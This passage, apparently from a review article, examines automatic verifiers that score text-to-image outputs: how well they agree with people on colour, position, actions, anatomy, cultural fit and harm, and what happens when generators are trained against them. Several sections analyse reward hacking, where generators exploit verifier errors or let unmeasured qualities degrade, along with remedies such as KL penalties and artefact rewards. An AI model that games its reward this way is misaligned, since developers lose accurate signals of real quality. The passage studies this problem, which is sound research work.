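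Colour names also have no sharp boundaries. Li and colleagues used some of the 3,947 human decisions behind their pixel program to set its hue ranges. Hue alone was not enough, so the program has further rules to separate pale red from pink and muted blue-violet from bright blue. People agree well enough about these colours for a program to apply their judgments.

Coloured light makes the problem harder in realistic pictures. In their instructions to raters, Kamath and colleagues give the example of an apple that could pass for dark purple in its purple surroundings. They suggest accepting it as a black apple that reflects the purple around it. A program that measured only pixel colour might reject it.

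### Position and size

To judge whether one object is "left of" another, a rater has to know whose left is meant. Kamath and colleagues told raters to judge from the viewer's position, not from that of an object in the picture. Under their instructions, a backpack that is behind a sandwich and to its left counts as "left of" it. An object counts as "above" another if it is higher in either the three-dimensional scene or the flat picture. GenEval, which compares bounding boxes, checks only the second.

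Li and colleagues had to turn each such word into numbers. If a prompt asks for a circle between two squares whose centres are 200 pixels apart, the circle's centre must lie between 15% and 85% of the way from one square to the other, and within 15 pixels of the line joining them. For "closer than", the smaller gap must be at most 90% of the larger one and at least 4 pixels shorter. The English words don't specify these figures, so someone has to choose them before the program can apply them consistently.

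This approach works for comparing the sizes of two shapes, but not for deciding whether a single shape is large. The program measures size as the geometric mean of a shape's width and height, after trimming stray pixels at the edges. People's decisions gave a usable ratio for "larger than" but no stable boundary for "large". A more precise measurement wouldn't have helped, because the program already measured each shape almost to the pixel. In ordinary prompts, "large" also depends on the kind of object, since a large mouse is smaller than a small elephant.

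### Actions between objects

GenEval 2 tests three actions: chasing, playing with and jumping over. Soft-TIFA's average score for them was 31.4%, less than half the human score of 65.0%. If both scores cover the same images, the vision-language model gave the actions that people accepted an average probability of at most about 48% (31.4 / 65.0), and less if it gave any credit to actions that people rejected. It therefore assigned middling or low probabilities to many actions that people considered clear.

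One possible reason is that a still image contains no movement. A person who sees two running animals infers a chase from their postures, distance apart and gaze, but the same picture could show both animals running from something else. The evidence for an action is therefore less direct than the evidence for a colour.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the gap to a weakness of the vision-language model. That is probably most of the explanation, but only one rater judged each image, so the data can't show how well people agree about chasing. A better model should close the gap if people agree, but if they don't, developers also need a rule for what a chase looks like.

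Scoring every image of a chase too low by the same amount would do little harm in training, because training depends on how the images for each prompt rank against each other. Strictness is a bigger problem if the verifier gives nearly all the images low scores and the remaining differences are mostly noise.

### Objects that nobody requested

Finding an extra object is often easy, but deciding whether it is a mistake requires knowing what the user wanted. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by telling the generator in every prompt not to add other coloured objects, but few users write prompts that way. In Ban and colleagues' example, "a country road in an Impressionist style", the generator could legitimately add a woman or some flowers.

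They label prompts strict, neutral or open to try to recognise what the user wanted. The classifier labelled 3,140 of about 10,000 training prompts strict, so for most prompts an extra object isn't clearly a fault. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as a check, and the classifier agreed with their labels on 77.8%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.66. On the simpler question of whether a prompt was strict, agreement was 89.5%, and the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.75.

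Of the 89 disagreements over the three labels, 80 were between neighbouring categories, such as neutral and open. Intent therefore seems to be recognisable, though the boundaries between categories are blurred. But the classifier missed some strict prompts and labelled 20 others strict when the researchers did not. A verifier that relied on those 20 labels would penalise additions that the user might have liked.

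The comparison used one agreed label per prompt, so it doesn't show how often two people would independently choose the same label. The researchers also had to guess what the original users wanted. When a prompt really is ambiguous, a better classifier can only make a better guess, but the user can say what they meant.

### Anatomy, style and beauty

A hand with six fingers is usually wrong even when the prompt doesn't specify five, so a checklist based on the prompt can miss the error. In one example that Kamath and colleagues showed their raters, an image for "two dogs" contains two dogs, but one has two faces. The correct answers were that the image matches the prompt and that its quality is poor.

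Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, tested people and multimodal models on four properties separately. They generated images whose labels they already had. For anatomy, for example, they posed a 3D human body model with its joints either inside or outside the normal range. The table compares a human evaluator, the best model trained specifically for each task, and two general models from 2024.

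| Test | Human | Trained model | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the body anatomically possible? | 78.2% | 57.6% | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| Are the objects in the right direction from each other? | 99% | 91.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Is the image in the requested style? | 79% | 81.8% | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| How beautiful is the image? (correlation with the label) | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

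On anatomy, the general models were barely more accurate than chance (50%), and training helped little. They often called a running or kicking body impossible. When Parthasarathy and colleagues had the models estimate the joint angles first, the angles were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. The human evaluator did much better on the same kind of image, so the models were missing evidence that the images contained.

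Current models may do better than those from 2024, but they still need this check. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored 18 generators on 56 criteria in *Qwen-Image-Bench*. The best generator scored about 65 overall, yet none reached 44 on anatomy, animals, physical logic or contact between objects.

The labels explain much of the trained model's apparent advantage on style. Each label recorded which of six style-specific versions of a generator had made the image, and the model had been trained on many examples from each version. A person may reasonably see little difference between categories such as "art" and "scenery". A classifier can work well when developers fix a set of styles and supply examples. When a prompt names no style, there is nothing to check, which is why raters in another part of the study often marked style as "not relevant".

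Comparison can make a vague style requirement easier to check. Ban and colleagues wanted to detect cartoons that had become too photorealistic during training. It is hard to say how much realism is too much in a single image, so their verifier also receives an image that the original model made for the same prompt. The verifier judges which of the two looks more photorealistic, once with the images in each order, and needs no absolute limit on realism.

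The beauty test has a weaker ground truth because its labels were scores from another model, AesExpert. The trained model's correlation of 0.85 shows that it learned to imitate AesExpert, not that it judges beauty better than a person.

Parthasarathy and colleagues also collected human judgments on pairs of ordinary generated images. More than 40 AI researchers rated which image was better overall and on six separate attributes. The correlations with GPT-4o's ratings were:

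| Attribute | Correlation between GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|
| Presence of requested objects | 0.50 |
| Composition | 0.47 |
| Overall quality | 0.46 |
| Anatomy | 0.40 |
| Aesthetics | 0.38 |
| Visual artefacts | 0.35 |
| Style | 0.34 |

Kappa was much lower, between 0.11 and 0.23, probably because it counted ratings that were close on the five-point scale as complete disagreements. Only one person rated each pair, so agreement between people could not be measured directly.

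People's overall ratings were strongly correlated with every attribute except the presence of requested objects, which was the attribute that GPT-4o judged best. A developer who automates the easiest check may therefore be measuring the property that matters least when people choose between two pictures. The check is still useful, since a user who needs four giraffes may care a great deal about the number, but a good score on objects can't replace a measure of overall preference.

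A verifier can still learn a particular group's taste. Li, Hu and colleagues trained their judge on labels from 80 annotators from art academies, with at least three reviews per image. Its rankings correlated with those of experts at 0.92. However, earlier studies found that rankings are easier to match than verdicts on single images, and the experts' taste may differ from that of visitors to a public arena. Choosing the experts also meant choosing which standard of beauty the generator should meet.

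### Cultural fit

A prompt can also imply things it doesn't state. For "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", many people would expect a priest and a sacred fire. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested such expectations with 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. Four generators produced 3,637 images, and three people who had grown up in the relevant country rated each one.

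The raters found something missing or wrong in 44% of their ratings for prompt alignment. They then recorded whether the problem concerned something stated in the prompt or something the culture implied:

| What the image got wrong | Share of faulted ratings |
|---|---|
| Only stated elements | 50.3% |
| Only unstated elements | 31.2% |
| Both | 17.9% |

A perfect checklist of the words in the prompt would therefore have missed the problem in almost a third of these cases. About two thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned elements stated in the prompt, compared with about a third of those from Japan and Iran, so the checklist would cover much less of what users in Japan and Iran noticed.

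Automatic scores agreed poorly with the raters, who also agreed poorly with each other. The best automatic score for prompt alignment came from a model trained on human preferences and ratings, and its correlation with the raters was 0.31. The raters' correlation with each other was 0.38, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32. Nayak and colleagues note that a varied group of raters produces more interpretations. A verifier could agree with raters almost as well as they agree with each other and still be unreliable at predicting what any one person expects.

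Developers can make some of these expectations checkable by writing them into the prompt. Nayak and colleagues had a language model add cultural details to 200 prompts on which image generators had done badly, and an automatic judge's average score rose from 7.3 to 8.4. No human ratings confirmed the gain, and the method relies on the language model to choose appropriate cultural details. If it adds a stereotype, a generator that follows the prompt will draw it, and a verifier that checks the image against the prompt will pass it.

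Stereotypes raise a further difficulty because they may not be evident in any single image. If a generator puts every Polish grandmother in a headscarf (an invented example), each picture may be plausible even though the pattern is wrong. Nayak and colleagues' raters flagged 10% to 16% of each generator's images as stereotypical, but the study had only one image per generator for each prompt, so the raters couldn't see such patterns. A program could count headscarves across 1,000 images, but people would still have to decide what proportion would be fair.

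How raters give their verdicts also matters. In this study, which asked about single images, overall scores correlated more strongly with prompt alignment (0.68) than with image quality (0.45). Parthasarathy and colleagues found that requested objects had little influence when people compared two images. The studies used different prompts and raters, so the format may not explain all of the difference. Neither result gives a universal weight for faithfulness.

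### Harm and offence

Raters may disagree about an image because one of them was careless or lacked information, or because the instructions were unclear. Developers can reduce such disagreement with attention checks, better-informed raters and clearer rules. But raters may also understand an image equally well and still disagree about whether it is harmful, in which case there may be no single correct verdict for a verifier to learn.

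In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied this with 637 raters and 1,000 pairs of prompts and images. The images involved sexual content, violence or bias. They recruited similar numbers of people from 30 groups, defined by combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and gave each pair to 20 to 30 or more raters. Raters could answer "unsure" if they lacked the context to judge. The main analysis excluded people who failed attention checks, which should have removed many of the careless ratings.

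Agreement was still low, with a reliability of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured pairs on which earlier raters had split, so this figure overstates how much people disagree about harmful images in general. But some of the disagreement followed a pattern across groups of raters. The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group gave a higher harm score than one from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

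| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Random mistakes wouldn't produce consistent differences between groups. Some groups also agreed more among themselves than with outsiders. Among Black raters aged 18 to 27, internal agreement was 1.39 times as high as agreement with everyone else, the largest ratio for any combination of age and ethnicity. These results suggest that experience or values explain part of the disagreement.

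Group differences don't explain all of the disagreement. A probability of 0.57 is close to even, so knowing a rater's ethnicity does little to help predict their verdict on a particular image. Much of the disagreement was within groups, and it could reflect personal values, different uses of the five-point scale or remaining carelessness. A verifier that replaced one average verdict with 30 group averages would still misrepresent many individuals.

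Asking separately about harm to oneself and harm to others helps distinguish raters' errors from differences between them. A rating of harm to others is partly a prediction, which even a careful rater can get wrong. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that White women often justified their ratings by possible effects on other people, and warns that this may lead to overestimates of harm. Developers could test these predictions by asking the people concerned. But when a rater reports that an image is harmful to them personally, a majority who disagree can't show that the report is wrong.

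Instead of returning one verdict, a verifier could predict what share of each group would object to an image. Suppose 20% of all users and 60% of a religious minority would find an image offensive. A verifier trained on majority votes would accept the image, and a test against majority votes would count that as correct. A verifier that reported both figures would give developers better information, but someone would still have to decide whether objections from 60% of the minority are enough to reject the image.

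## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a verifier?

A verifier can agree with people on 90% of images and still approve mostly wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of right images and 10% of wrong ones. If half of a generator's images are right, then out of 1,000 images the verifier accepts 450 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of the accepted images are right. On a harder prompt, perhaps only 5% of the images are right. The verifier then accepts 45 of the 50 right images and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted images are right. In general,

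share of accepted images that are right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the share of all images that are right, a is the share of right images that the verifier accepts, and b is the share of wrong images that it accepts.

Agreement is 90% and AUROC is 0.90 on both prompts. Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.43, which gives some warning. Hard prompts also matter most in training, because a developer gains little from prompts that the generator already gets right. The generators tested on GenEval 2 got between 2.5% and 35.8% of prompts entirely right. At those rates, 19% of the images that this verifier accepted would be right for the weakest generator, and 83% for the strongest.

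### Repeated sampling and repeated training

The simplest way to use a verifier is to keep generating images until it accepts one. The table shows how often this produces a correct image when 5% of the generator's images are correct. Attempts in which the verifier accepts no image count as failures.

| Maximum number of images | Perfect verifier | 90%/10% verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
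| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

Extra sampling cannot raise the result above 32% with the imperfect verifier, because only 32% of the images it accepts are right. Picking the image with the highest graded score has a similar problem. An image can score highest because it is good or because the verifier overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated image.

Training against a verifier changes which images the generator produces. In a simplified model of this process, each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of image in proportion to how often the verifier accepts it, so the outcome depends on how the verifier's errors are distributed across those kinds.

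If the verifier's errors are random, a right image is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one, whatever the wrong one looks like, so the ratio of right to wrong images grows ninefold in each round. The average reward is b + (a − b) × p, where a is the chance that a right image passes, b is the chance that a wrong one does, and p is the share of right images. This reward rises with p as long as a is greater than b. Random errors slow the training down, but the model still learns to produce a larger share of right images.

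Now suppose that the verifier always accepts one particular kind of wrong image, such as a giraffe with two heads, and rejects all other wrong images. If a tenth of the wrong images are of this kind, the verifier still accepts 10% of wrong images and its agreement with people is still 90%. But the results of training are very different:

| Round | Right images if errors are random | Right images if errors repeat |
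|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 30% |
| 3 | 97% | 28% |

After ten rounds with repeating errors, only about 16% of the images are correct. The share falls because the verifier accepts every two-headed giraffe but only 90% of the correct images. By then the acceptance rate is about 98%, while in the successful run it can't exceed 90%, so a developer who looked only at the reward would choose the worse model.

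Real training moves in smaller steps and has other safeguards, so these numbers aren't forecasts. But a frozen detector's errors are more like the second case, because it tends to make the same mistake on similar images. An audit that reports only a false positive rate can't distinguish the two cases.

### Exploiting errors and neglecting the rest

Training against a verifier can fail in two ways. The generator may exploit the verifier's mistakes, as when a detector counts four giraffes where people see three giraffes and a smudge. Or the verdict may be correct while the image gets worse in ways the verifier doesn't check, as when a picture does contain four giraffes but is blurred and has no background.

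A more accurate counter would fix the smudge but not the blur, because a counter doesn't measure sharpness. To keep qualities the verifier doesn't measure from getting worse, developers need to add another reward or limit how far training can change the generator.

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) give an example of neglect. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward from a text reader, and the lettering took up more and more of each picture until little of the scene remained. The text reader may still have read every letter correctly. As the model's spelling improved, it got worse at drawing the requested objects, and its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

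Malformed objects can be hard to classify. If a detector labels a badly bent tennis racket "tennis racket", it may be wrong, or it may have correctly recognised a racket without being asked to judge its shape.

### One generator, four rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of four rewards by training Janus-Pro, an open-weight model that can both read and draw images, for about 3,000 steps with each. The rewards were the preference model HPS; Grounding DINO, a detector that can look for any named object; a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

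During training, they also tracked scores that were not part of the reward:

| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetics | Correct objects, match with the prompt | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
| Detector | Detector score | Preference, aesthetics, technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Prompt-matching judge | The judge's own score | Preference, aesthetics, technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
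| HPS and detector | Both, moderately | No clear fall | Still oversaturated |

Three broader scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not improve consistently under any reward. The HPS run was the least stable, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards. The examples include warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one sound and one malformed image for the same prompt, as judged by people. They then checked which image each scorer rated higher:

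| Scorer | Sound image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt-matching judge | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA (technical quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |

The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, or 71%. In the other 59, it scored the sound image higher 46 times. It therefore mostly failed to detect malformed objects, and did not generally score them higher. When the scores tie, training does not push the model towards the sound image. HPS never tied, but it scored the sound image higher only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance with this many pairs. Its scores probably reflected other differences between the images, such as colour.

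These results look more like neglect than exploitation. Hong and colleagues call the problem reward hacking, which on their definition requires the images to get worse. Their evidence for that is mixed. They had GPT-4o score realism on a separate benchmark, WISE, for versions of Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters:

| Reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
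|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Prompt-matching judge | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o rated the smaller model's images as more realistic after training with any of the four rewards. For the larger model, realism fell with HPS and the detector but rose slightly with the other two rewards. The original model probably drew many malformed objects already, and the rewards did not discourage this.

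### Adding a reward for sound objects

ArtifactReward, the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose, uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to look for malformed or unrealistic content. The model's weights stay fixed, and only its instructions change. The first version asked simply whether the image had any unrealistic artefacts. A program tested the question on about 200 labelled images, had a language model reflect on the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best separated the two kinds of image. The final version mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is

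ArtifactReward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where "no" means that the image has no artefacts.

ArtifactReward rated the sound image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, tied on 2 and was wrong on 39. Its accuracy was 80%, counting each tie as half, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers. Hong and colleagues don't report a split between the images used to tune the question and the test pairs, so accuracy may be lower on new images.

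In training, ArtifactReward improved realism with every reward and both model sizes, as the table shows. It also improved the match with the prompt in most cases, but usually lowered aesthetic scores when the original reward included HPS, probably because the colours became less vivid.

This is good evidence that a small amount of human labelling can cover a gap in a verifier. But AI models judged the results on both benchmarks, and ArtifactReward preferred the malformed image in 19% of the pairs. Longer training could make the kinds of flaw it misses more common.

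### Keeping the model close to the original

A developer can't write a reward for every quality that might get worse. The KL penalty in *Flow-GRPO* protects the neglected qualities indirectly. Training then tries to raise

reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For the generators that Liu and colleagues trained, the distance at each drawing step depends on the squared difference between the two models' predictions. Large changes are therefore expensive unless they bring a large gain in reward.

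Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's detector-based rules and, separately, with a text-reading reward. The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, and text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. They also ran both experiments without the penalty and compared image quality on a varied set of other prompts:

| Training | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
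| Original model | 63% GenEval, 59% text | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text, no penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text, with penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

Task scores are nearly the same with and without the penalty, but quality drops sharply without it, so the drop can't be detected from the reward. The penalty slowed training, and even with it Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. They report that stopping early doesn't have the same effect as the penalty, which let training reach the high reward without the loss of quality.

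Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, also needed the penalty. When they trained the same generator on GenEval without it, performance deteriorated badly or the model collapsed. A small penalty (β = 0.001) was enough to reach 97%. They left the penalty out of most of their other experiments because it slowed training.

Wang and colleagues found that quality fell when they repeated the method of Liu and colleagues without a KL penalty. They measured quality as the average of three scores (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), with the original model set to 1. After training on GenEval, the task score was 0.94 and the quality average was 0.84. After training on text, they were 0.94 and 0.88. These results match the unpenalised rows in the table above. Because the runs had no penalty, they don't contradict the claim that training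 with one does little harm.

Wang and colleagues traced part of the damage to the training method. Such methods normally limit how much a single update can raise or lower an image's probability. They divide the image's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and stop pushing this ratio further from 1 once it has moved too far. In image generators of this kind, the ratio tends to fall below 1, so the upper limit almost never applies. As a result, nothing restrains overconfident updates towards high-reward images, while the lower limit still restrains updates away from low-reward images.

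GRPO-Guard recentres the ratio and evens out the size of the updates across drawing steps. The table compares it with the standard methods, again without a KL penalty:

| Generator and reward | Task score, standard | Task score, GRPO-Guard | Quality, standard | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
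| Flux.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The amount of damage therefore depends on the training method as well as the verifier. But quality still fell by 11% in the first row, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a better training method can't remove the flaws in the reward itself.

### What a score of 95% means

Liu and colleagues' 95% score comes from the same detector that supplied the training reward. It shows that the generator learned to pass GenEval, but not that people would accept 95% of the images. Since GenEval wrongly rejects many good images, training may have taught the generator to draw objects in ways the detector recognises, which would raise the score even if people saw no improvement.

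Other results suggest that much of the gain was real. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on 60 kinds of object, its GenEval score on 20 other kinds rose from 64% to 90%. Training on counts of two to four raised accuracy on counts of five and six from 13% to 48%. Both tests used GenEval's detector. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with its own automatic scorers, the score for 2D positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the score for counts from 0.59 to 0.68, although the score for texture fell slightly. These gains are harder to explain as tricks that work on only one detector.

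The evidence that image quality survived is also limited, because good scores don't rule out an increase in malformed objects. Liu and colleagues looked for reward hacking with Aesthetic Score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. These scores can detect a general loss of quality, as the runs without a penalty show. But in the 202 pairs from Hong and colleagues, DeQA was no better than chance at picking the well-formed image, and Aesthetic Score favoured the malformed one.

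The images a verifier scores during training may also differ from those users will see. Liu and colleagues used 10 drawing steps in training and 40 for the finished model. Wang and Yu found that the randomness added in training also leaves visible noise in the pictures, which can distort the scores. Their alternative removes enough existing noise at each step to offset what it adds. It raised text accuracy from 96.6% to 97.5% but made no difference to the final GenEval score, so noise seems to be a minor problem for these verifiers, though an audit on finished images would miss it.

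### Preference models have the same problem

Replacing the verifier with a preference model doesn't prevent exploitation. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with CLIP, with the similar model BLIP-2, and with the preference models ImageReward and PickScore. Too much training with any of the four made the sample images less faithful to the prompt and less realistic.

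They also tested the scorers on 27,500 images, with three human annotators for each. The table shows AUROC for three kinds of prompt:

| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counts | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The preference models did better overall, but they were weak on counts, where a detector has a clear advantage. For the prompt "an apple and a deer", ImageReward gave 0.80 to an image people accepted and 1.45 to one they rejected. Such errors matter most among the highest-scoring images, because training favours those, so Kim and colleagues also measured average precision for the five highest-scoring of each prompt's 50 images, where 1 means people accepted all five. On counts, PickScore reached only 0.71 and ImageReward 0.61.

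Their remedy, TextNorm, compares the score for the real prompt with the scores the same image would get for similar but wrong prompts:

adjusted score = e^(r₀/τ) / (e^(r₀/τ) + e^(r₁/τ) + … + e^(r_m/τ))

Here r₀ is the score for the real prompt, r₁ to r_m are the scores for the m alternatives, and τ controls how strongly differences between scores count. Suppose an image scores 1.0 for "two dogs", 0.9 for "three dogs" and −1.0 for "three cats", with τ = 1. The adjusted score is only 0.49, because the scores for two and three dogs are so close. If the score for "three dogs" were −0.5, the adjusted score would be 0.74. Used together with a combination of ImageReward and PickScore, the adjusted score raised average precision on counts to 0.88.

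Preference models and verifiers tend to miss different flaws. A generator trained against a detector can lose visual quality, while one trained against a preference model may exaggerate whatever that model scores highly. Wang and Yu found that images optimised for PickScore or HPSv2 often had too much detail, and they warn that a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a better image.

Training against a verifier can also reduce variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, quality scores rose, but different random starting points produced nearly identical pictures. Wang and colleagues saw nearly identical faces and distorted body proportions, even though their average quality score had risen to 1.16. A scorer that rates one image at a time can't detect a loss of variety. The KL penalty prevented the collapse for Liu and colleagues because it acts on the whole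 range of images the model can produce.

### A critic's habits can spread

A verifier that explains its verdicts can also teach the generator to add details the user didn't request. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li et al., November 2026) studies training on a critic's written corrections instead of a numerical reward. The critic, a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-32B, examines each image and, if the image fails, writes a more explicit prompt. The generator then learns to respond to the original prompt as it would to the new one. In one example, the user asked for "four brown monkeys" and the image had three. The critic's new prompt addressed the missing monkey but also added a mossy log and golden sunset light.

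To test whether such habits spread, Li and colleagues told the critic to include warm sunset light in every rewritten prompt. They compared two existing methods with their own, called Hindsight Twins. One existing method learns directly from the rewritten prompt. The other learns from the difference between the rewritten prompt and a description of the faulty image in the user's words. The table shows how many of the images had sunset light:

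| Generator | Before training | Rewritten prompt | Difference method | Hindsight Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 1.4% | 87.1% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2.2% | 82.1% | 99.6% | 2.4% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 2.7% | 85.0% | 89.9% | 2.1% |

The sunset instruction changed only about 1% of the critic's pass-or-fail decisions on the same 800 images from Qwen-Image-2512, so an audit of agreement would not have revealed the problem. The GenEval 2 score can miss it too, because the benchmark's questions don't cover unrequested lighting. With the difference method, FLUX.2-klein's score rose from 23.5 to 26.7 while nearly all its pictures came to show sunsets.

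The habit spread through the rewritten prompts, so this experiment doesn't show that a pass-or-fail reward would spread it. Because the verdicts were so similar, such a reward would probably have passed on little of the sunset preference. A numerical reward can still spread a habit if it gives higher scores to images with that habit, as HPS seems to do for vivid colours.

Hindsight Twins removes the habit by writing two versions of the critic's prompt that differ only in the mistake. One describes four brown monkeys on a log at sunset, and the other three. The generator learns from the difference between its predictions for the two versions, so the log and the sunset largely cancel out.

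Li and colleagues also tested random mistakes by replacing some critiques with ones written for other failed images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, replacing half the critiques lowered the difference method's score from 30.2 to 27.8, still above the original model's 19.6. The sunset habit lowered it to 16.0. As in the simplified model of training, a consistent bias did far more damage than random errors.

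Li and colleagues used two judges. Qwen3-VL-8B belongs to the same family as the critic, so it might share errors that training could exploit, while InternVL3.5-38B comes from another family. Hindsight Twins, with the ordinary critic, improved all three generators' scores under both judges. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the score rose by 11.1 points under Qwen3-VL-8B and 12.5 under InternVL3.5-38B. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from a weakness specific to the Qwen models, although two vision-language models may still share mistakes that people would notice.

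## Do people prefer the models that verifiers train?

The most direct test would train one generator twice, once with a verifier as the reward and once with a preference model. People would then choose between the two models' images without knowing which was which. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, but three studies come close. Ban and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on one generator, although AI models did most of the judging. Li and colleagues had people judge a generator trained entirely by pixel programs. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had experts rate generators trained with a text reader and with a preference model, but didn't compare the two with each other.

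### Checklist, preference model or both

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight generator with 32 billion parameters, with several different rewards. They tested each version on 1,000 prompts from arena users. For each prompt, Gemini-3.5-Flash chose between an image from the tuned model and one from the untuned model. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and conflicting verdicts counted as half a win. A score of 50% means no improvement. As a check, GPT-5.4 judged the same models.

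| Reward | Wins according to Gemini | Wins according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference model only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with penalties for unrequested content on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Both, with those penalties only on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |

The model trained only on the checklist lost almost two-thirds of its comparisons with the model it started from. Its sample images were less detailed, and some no longer had the requested style or scenery. A barely recognisable mountain earns the same credit on a checklist as a beautiful one, so the images could get worse in other ways without lowering the reward.

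Training on the preference model alone failed in the opposite way, adding generic decoration and dropping requested content. Gemini judged that the images matched their prompts less and less well as training went on, while their general quality held up. Both AI judges found that combining the two rewards worked much better than using either alone.

Some combinations of scorers don't work. Ban and colleagues also tried a published recipe that alternates between preference models, GenEval's detector and a text reader. The resulting model won only 29.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 39.6% of those judged by GPT-5.4. FLUX.2-dev was already a strong generator, and the older scorers may have pushed it towards worse images than it produced before training.

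The last two rows of the table show tests of the gate that limits the penalties to strict prompts. Without the gate, training removed clutter but also background detail that the prompt allowed. One image ended up with a flat white background.

The gain from 58.9% to 64.2% is uncertain because it was less than one percentage point in two other tests. When PickScore replaced the arena preference model, the score was 57.7% without the extra checklist and 58.1% with the gated one. On a separate set of 791 prompts, the scores were 55.6% and 56.3%. Penalising unrequested content on every prompt lowered the score to 52.0% in the PickScore test and 49.9% on the separate prompts. The gate may therefore help mainly by preventing this drop.

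More preference data also helped, as the earlier comparison of preference models showed, but checklists made up for having far less of it. The tuned generator won 60.7% of comparisons with checklists and a preference model trained on 100,000 pairs of images, compared with 50.7% with no checklist and a preference model trained on about five million pairs. Gemini judged both sets of comparisons.

### Cancelling the reward for an exploit

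Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the 64.2% model, found two recurring problems, and built a detector for each. The model added unrequested, garbled writing, for example on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as that of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow.

The obvious way to use a detector is to add its verdict to the reward, but then the generator can raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. They used a veto instead:

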